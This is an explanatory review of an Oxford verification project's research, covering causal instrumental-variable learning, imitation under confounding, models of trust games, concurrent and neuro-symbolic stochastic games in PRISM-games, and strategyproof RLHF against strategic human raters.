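Adjustment requires data on the common causes, which are often unrecorded. Airlines raise fares in the holidays, when more people want to fly, so higher fares can appear to increase ticket sales. In *Learning Decision Policies with Instrumental Variables through Double Machine Learning*, Shao, Soleymani and colleagues (2024) used an *instrumental variable*, which changes the decision, affects the outcome only through that decision, and is unrelated to the hidden causes. The price of fuel could serve as one. Suppose that when fuel is expensive, fares average £20 more and an airline sells ten fewer seats on each flight. If fuel prices affect sales only through fares, each extra pound on the fare reduces sales by half a seat per flight.

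Real relations are seldom this simple, so the team's method, DML-IV, uses neural networks. Some predict fares and sales from fuel prices and other known conditions. Another then estimates the effect of fares on sales by fitting those predictions. Errors in the first networks would normally distort the last one. The team reduced this problem by using a training objective that is insensitive to small errors and by training the first networks on different data from the last. Under the paper's assumptions, the error in the estimated effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N examples, the same rate as for data with no hidden common causes. Four times as much data therefore halves the error.

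In a simulated ticket market where the networks had to infer the type of customer from an image, DML-IV consistently learned a nearly optimal pricing policy from 2,000 examples. A real market could violate the method's assumptions. For example, if expensive fuel coincided with a recession, people might fly less for reasons unrelated to fares.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) applied the idea to learning by copying an expert. An airline's pricing expert may know about a coming festival that is missing from the records. Changing operating costs also move the recorded prices in ways the expert did not intend. A good imitator must infer the festival's influence and ignore the random changes in cost.

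The method uses the earlier part of the record as the instrument. If cost changes from more than k steps ago are unrelated to today's, the old record can help predict the expert's intention but not today's random change. The imitator's policy π must satisfy

E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0,

where a_t is the recorded action, h_t is the history up to now and h_{t−k} is the history up to k steps ago. Averaged over cases with the same old history, the policy's actions must therefore match the recorded ones.

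The team trained imitators on 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, in a ticket-pricing task and three simulated robot tasks. Its method earned the highest reward of the imitators in all four tasks. In the pricing task, ordinary copying did little better than random actions, even when the imitator could use the history. The new method's advantage over the best rival nearly disappeared when k reached 20, because records that old contained little information about current demand.

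The method also assumes that the random change is added to the expert's action, and that the user knows k or an upper limit for it, which data generally cannot confirm. Shao and colleagues warn that the first assumption often fails in healthcare. CORDIS lists the paper as appearing at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The grant supported Kwiatkowska's work on both papers, while Shao had other funding.

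### Modelling people's choices

These models represent a person's behaviour as a table of probabilities or a policy to copy. In *Modelling human-like decision making and social trust using probabilistic programming*, Olejnik (2022) tried to represent the beliefs and motives behind that behaviour. His "cognitive stochastic multiplayer games" give each agent physical goals, such as money, and mental goals, such as keeping someone's trust or avoiding guilt. Each agent knows its own mental state but has to estimate those of other agents, using rules of thumb that the modeller supplies.

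The agents are "soft" maximisers of expected utility, which means they usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. In the standard form of this model, an agent chooses an action a with probability proportional to exp(α × EU(a)), where EU(a) is the action's expected utility. When α is 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows the agent becomes almost perfectly rational.

Suppose an agent must either keep a sum of money or share it equally with the person who entrusted it to them. Keeping it scores 1 for money and 0 for the other person's trust, while sharing scores 0.5 for money and 1 for trust. If the agent gives money a weight of 0.6 and trust 0.4, keeping has a utility of 0.6 and sharing 0.7. With α = 10, the agent shares 73% of the time. An agent who cared only about money would share less than 1% of the time.

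An observer can also reason in the other direction, from an agent's action to its type. If the observer initially considers the two types equally likely, seeing the agent share raises the probability that it cares about trust to 99%. Olejnik wrote the model in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language that supports reasoning in both directions.

### The trust game

Olejnik tested the model with the trust game, a standard experiment in economics. As Nasvytis (2021) explains in *Trust and Time Preference*, one player receives some money and may send any part of it to another. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. A purely selfish second player would return nothing in a single round, so a first player who expected this would send nothing. Real first players often do send money, and real second players often return some.

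In Olejnik's experiment, people were randomly assigned to invest or receive the investment in a game against a bot whose decisions came from his framework. The model predicted their behaviour about as well as the best existing methods, and better in some circumstances. Unlike other approaches, it combined prior beliefs with what each player had seen the other do. The result is evidence that the model can predict play in this game, but not that people represent trust or guilt as it does.

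Trust in a bot may also differ from trust in a person. *In bot we trust* (2023), an online experiment with 539 people, found that players returned money less often to a bot than to a human. *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025) found that in repeated games people were more tolerant of uncooperative behaviour from an AI than from a human. A model fitted to play against a bot might therefore predict poorly how people behave when they work together. It would also need further testing before a robot could use it in a task with physical rather than financial stakes.

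### Does deep learning lack causal reasoning?

The project's own later work counts against its broad premise that deep learning cannot reason about interventions. DML-IV uses neural networks to estimate how sales would change if the airline changed its fares. In the imitation experiments, networks trained by ordinary copying failed, but others learned useful policies from the same data using a different training objective and extra assumptions about the hidden causes. Neural networks can therefore overcome the limits of passive data when they are given such assumptions.

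Language models can learn causal knowledge from text, which is another reason to doubt the premise. A user can also give a model a causal diagram and the relevant probabilities, and a question like the clinic's then becomes an algebra problem.

However, a correct answer to a familiar question may come from memory. A model might repeat that expensive fuel raises fares, but fail to predict what would happen in an invented market with different rules. A fair test would use unfamiliar variables, or change the facts and check whether the answer changes as it should. Even a model that passed would not provide the guarantee that the circuits do. The clinic's bound of 0.385 covers every combination of rates in the stated ranges, and anyone can check the calculation.

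The case for explicit models of people has also become weaker. Researchers fine-tuned a language model on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments, and it predicted the behaviour of new participants better than existing cognitive models. It also predicted behaviour well when the stories and tasks changed. So accurate prediction does not always require a modeller to write down people's beliefs and goals. Olejnik's approach still lets an analyst change one belief, such as how far a person trusts a robot, and see how the person's choices change.

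## Games between agents, and what the project delivered by 2026

Olejnik's model predicts how a person will behave towards another agent. A robot's designer must also decide how the robot should act while others choose their own actions. The project studied this problem with concurrent stochastic games, using PRISM-games 3.0, which the team released in 2020.

Earlier versions of PRISM-games let only one player choose in each state, so the others saw that choice before they moved. This can distort the results, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues showed in *PRISM-games 3.0* with a model of two investors playing against a stock market. When the players took turns, the market could see the investors' choices before acting against them, so the program underestimated the profit the investors could secure. Version 3.0 lets players choose at the same time.

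### One round of a game

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose one player chooses a row of this table, the other chooses a column at the same time, and the column player pays the row player the amount shown.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3 | 0 |
| **Down** | 1 | 2 |

A row player who always chooses Up is guaranteed only 0, and one who always chooses Down is guaranteed only 1. The row player can guarantee a higher average by choosing at random. If the row player chooses Up with probability p, the average payment is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p against Left and 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p against Right. These are equal when p is 1/4, which gives the row player 1.5 on average whatever the column player does. The column player can hold the average payment to 1.5 by choosing each column half the time, so 1.5 is the *value* of the game. If the column player could see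 the row first, the row player could guarantee only 1.

Every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value, by the minimax theorem. For larger tables, PRISM-games computes the value and the best probabilities by linear programming, which maximises a quantity subject to linear constraints.

### From one round to many

In a concurrent stochastic game, the players' actions also affect where they go next. Each state has its own table, and each entry combines the immediate reward with the expected value of the future:

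z(a, b) = r(s, a, b) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′),

where a and b are the two actions in state s, r is the reward, and v(s′) is the value of the next state s′. The difficulty is that the program needs the values of later states to fill in the tables, and it needs the tables to find the values.

It solves this by repetition. Suppose that after each round of the game above there is a 50% chance that the players play again. The program first sets the value of future rounds to zero and gets a value of 1.5. On the second pass, it adds 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 to every entry, which raises the value to 2.25. The third pass gives 2.625, and the values approach 3.

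If the number of rounds is fixed, the program can compute the exact answer by working backwards from the last round. Otherwise it stops when the values barely change from one pass to the next. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* that this rule does not guarantee a given accuracy. If the chance of another round were 99%, for example, the true value would be 150, and the answer would still be about 1 too low when a pass added only 0.01. The result in such cases is an approximation without a proved error bound, which is weaker than the certificates the project sought for neural networks.

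The program could handle games with more than three million states. In one example, a model with 159,202 states, two robots crossed a 10-by-10 grid in opposite directions. The program took just under two minutes to find how well one robot could do against the worst behaviour of the other. Solving the tables takes most of the time, so adding actions slows the program more than it slowed the turn-based version.

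### When the players' goals are not opposed

When two robots both want to avoid a collision, planning for the worst the other could do can make them needlessly cautious. PRISM-games 3.0 can instead compute a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the grid example, equilibrium strategies gave the robots a higher average chance of reaching their goals, but the calculation took 18 minutes.

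A game may have several equilibria. The 2020 version chose the one with the greatest *social welfare*, the sum of all players' results. *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) added a fairness criterion, which minimises the gap between the players' results. It also added *correlated equilibria*, in which a shared signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying.

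One example has three cars at a junction, where the second car's path conflicts with those of the other two. A car scores 5 for crossing safely, −5 for giving way, or −10 if all three give way, and far less for a crash. Maximising welfare always makes the second car wait, with scores of 5, −5 and 5. The fair correlated equilibrium uses a coin toss to decide whether the second car waits or the other two do. Each car then averages 0, so the total falls from 5 to 0.

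Without a signal, the fairest Nash equilibrium is much worse. The cars score about −9.3, −9.9 and −9.3, because all three nearly always give way. This outcome ranks above one in which two cars cross and one waits, because the fairness criterion is based only on the gap between scores.

Correlated equilibria are also much easier to compute. To find the best Nash equilibrium among three or more players, the program has to search through many combinations of actions and solve a nonlinear problem for each. Finding the correlated equilibrium with the greatest welfare takes a single linear program. For one type of random game with three players and four actions each, the Nash equilibrium took 598.5 seconds to compute and the correlated equilibrium took 0.08 seconds. However, a correlated equilibrium requires a signal that all the players receive.

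### Agents that see through a neural network

These games have a finite number of states, but a car's position can vary continuously, and the car may rely on a neural network to recognise where it is. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) introduced *neuro-symbolic* games to model this. A neural network turns the continuous state into one of a finite number of *percepts*, such as "the car is in this cell of the grid". Ordinary rules then determine which actions are available and what those actions do.

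The network divides the space into regions whose points all produce the same percept. In the team's parking example, two cars move around a square with sides of length 4, and the percepts divide it into 16 cells of width 1. But the same move may take cars from the same cell to different cells. Each move covers a distance of 0.5, so a car at 2.3 that moves right reaches 2.8 and stays in its cell, while a car at 2.7 reaches 3.2 and enters the next. The algorithm therefore splits the cell at 2.5.

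It finds such splits by working backwards from each region to the points that lead into it, the same kind of preimage calculation that PREMAP performs for a network's outputs. It then solves the table at one point in each region and assigns that value to the whole region. Yan and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, every point in a region has the same value at each pass, so one point is enough. For a network built from ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and otherwise output zero, the regions have flat boundaries that a computer can store exactly.

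In the parking game, one car tries to reach its chosen space while the other tries to crash into the first. The splitting gave each car an 8-by-8 grid, which made 4,096 pairs of cells for each of the two spaces the first car might choose. The calculation took 46 passes and 3,825 seconds, a little over an hour. This timed example used a simpler classifier with straight grid lines as boundaries, not a neural network, although the team also showed how a network with ten hidden neurons would divide the square. The run is therefore evidence that the method works on a small continuous game, but not that it scales to a car's vision system.

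The strategy it found also shows that a solution close to optimal for the stated rewards may not be what a designer wants. From one part of the square, the first car could not avoid a crash before reaching its space, so it moved to delay the crash. The model multiplied rewards and penalties by 0.6 for every step into the future, which made a later crash count for less.

*Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) covers players whose goals are not opposed. The team fixed the starting state and the number of steps, listed every possible course of the game, and ran the network at each state along the way. PRISM-games chose the best equilibrium separately at each step, which can give an arbitrarily poor total payoff. In a discrete six-step parking game, that method sent one car to collect a bonus, leaving it too little time to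 park. The team's method improved the plan by repeatedly reconsidering one course of the game while holding the rest fixed, and both cars then parked.

The same paper does include a game with real neural networks. Two aircraft each receive advice from a system of nine networks, and each pilot's trust in the advice changes during the game. The equilibrium strategies brought the aircraft to a safe separation sooner than the zero-sum strategies did. The result holds only for the chosen starting states and a limited number of steps, because the number of possible courses grows exponentially.

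### Acting on what the network sees

Both papers assume that an agent can base its decisions on the exact state, even though its network outputs only a percept. This assumption weakens their link with perception. A real car could determine only which cell it was in. It would have to keep a *belief*, a probability distribution over where it and the others might be, and update it after each observation. The value of the game would then depend on beliefs instead of positions, which makes it much harder to compute. Yan and colleagues noted that no general algorithm existed for such partially observable games.

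The same five researchers addressed this in two 2024 papers, *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* and *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*. According to the team's CORDIS report, the work produced some algorithms that compute strategies in advance and others that compute them online, during play. They cover discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less, as in the parking game. The online method seeks minimax strategies, which guard against the worst an opponent can do, so it does not extend the work on equilibria to agents with limited sight.

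### When raters try to influence an AI model

The group did more work on language models towards the end of the project. Its publications list on CORDIS includes a 2021 paper on occupational bias in language models, which Benussi co-wrote, and several papers on language models from 2025. One of the 2025 papers uses a language model to translate Python programs into C so that existing tools can verify them. In another, Pedro Orvalho and Kwiatkowska examined whether language models still understand a program after edits that leave its behaviour unchanged.

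The paper closest to the project's work on games is *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of outputs, an algorithm estimates from their choices how much they value different features, and the model learns to produce what they prefer. The usual methods assume that people answer honestly. The paper studies what happens when they answer strategically to move the model towards their own preferences.

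Suppose three raters disagree about formality, which the model can set anywhere from −1 to 1. Each rater's satisfaction is their weight multiplied by the setting, and the true weights are 1, 1 and −1. The weights add up to 1, so the model sets formality to 1. But if the third rater answers as though their weight were −3, the total becomes −1 and the model sets formality to −1. The third rater's satisfaction then rises from −1 to 1, while each of the other two raters' satisfaction falls from 1 to −1.

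A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. They showed that, under one of these methods, a single strategic rater can reduce average satisfaction from near its maximum to almost zero. In their worst case, the rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that no one, including the rater, cares about.

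Taking the median would prevent the third rater above from gaining by exaggerating, since the median of 1, 1 and −3 is still 1. But it may also ignore strong feelings that are real. If −3 is the third rater's honest weight, a formality of −1 would give the group a total satisfaction of 1, while the median formality of 1 gives a total of −1.

The paper's main result is that this conflict is unavoidable in general. With k raters, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. More data cannot help, because the proof rests on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting. In the form the paper uses, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Such a rule can do badly if that voter wants what everyone else dislikes, or if both options are worthless to everybody.

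Kleine Buening and colleagues then looked for a compromise. Their algorithm estimates each rater's weights, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the policy with the best result after allowing for errors in the estimates. Lying can still pay, but the bound on the gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when each rater makes n comparisons. The bound on the loss in average satisfaction has two parts:

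√(d/k) + κ k √(d/n),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and κ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. More raters reduce the first part but increase the second. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part the same.

These guarantees require satisfaction to be a weighted sum of known features and the model to be able to set each feature independently. The second requirement is doubtful for a language model, whose answers cannot easily become much more detailed without also becoming longer. The impossibility result therefore applies more generally than the algorithm, although it describes the worst case, and raters with similar preferences may lose much less.

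### Publications, theses and software

By April 2026, the list on CORDIS had 130 entries.

| Year | Journal articles | Conference and workshop papers, chapters | Reports and preprints | Theses | Software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2020 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| 2021 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| 2022 | 4 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 31 |
| 2023 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 19 |
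| 2024 | 4 | 19 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| 2025 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 21 |
| 2026 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **17** | **76** | **16** | **11** | **10** | **130** |

The total of 109 papers is a generous count of the project's output. One paper appears twice, in its conference and workshop versions. Kwiatkowska is not an author of 27 of the papers, and Parker is an author of 17 of those 27. Some are only distantly related to the project's central questions, such as a paper on pursuit games that Rui Yan wrote with colleagues elsewhere.

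The 11 theses also include work that the grant did not pay for. The University of Oxford lists only four of their authors as students supported by the project. Patane, who wrote on the robustness of Gaussian processes (another probabilistic learning method), held a Marie Curie fellowship. Santos completed his thesis on concurrent stochastic games in 2021, after joining the project as a researcher.

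Six of the ten software entries cover versions of PRISM (4.7, 4.8 and 4.9) and PRISM-games (3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.2.1). The other four are separate programs: DeepBayes for Bayesian neural networks, PREMAP for preimages, SafeDRL for verifying agents that learn by trial and error, and webppl-cognitive-agents for Olejnik's models of people. The team had planned to extend PRISM where practical, and did so for games. The list has no software release for the causal circuits, and the neuro-symbolic papers of 2022 used prototypes.

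### The official report and the remaining work

The team's CORDIS report for October 2022 to March 2024 describes "steady progress" in six areas: guarantees for neural networks, Bayesian networks, robust learning, causal inference, games between agents, and human-like decisions. The last area includes two lines of work on robots that share tasks with people. One plans a robot's movements to take account of a person's trust in it. The other ensures that a task is completed even when agents have a "trembling hand", meaning that they sometimes take an action they did not intend.

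The team's plans for future work included neuro-symbolic techniques, models with perception, trust between people and robots, and the integration of cognitive aspects into games. Integrating cognitive aspects had been one of the original objectives and was still unfinished four and a half years into the project. The group's 2024 paper *Expectation vs. Reality: Towards Verification of Psychological Games* took a step towards this by considering how to verify games in which a player's satisfaction can depend on beliefs as well as outcomes. The word "Towards" in its subtitle suggests that the method was still at an early stage.

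In February 2026, five months after the project ended, this was still the report on its CORDIS page. It omits the project's last 18 months, including the work on strategic raters. Other grants were already supporting related research at Oxford. According to the University of Oxford, Minghao Liu, who works on verifying neural networks for graphs, held a post for 2024–26 on FAIR, a project on responsible AI use in financial services. Francesco Quinzan, a co-author of the DML-IV paper, worked there in 2023–25 on ELSA, a European project on secure and safe AI.
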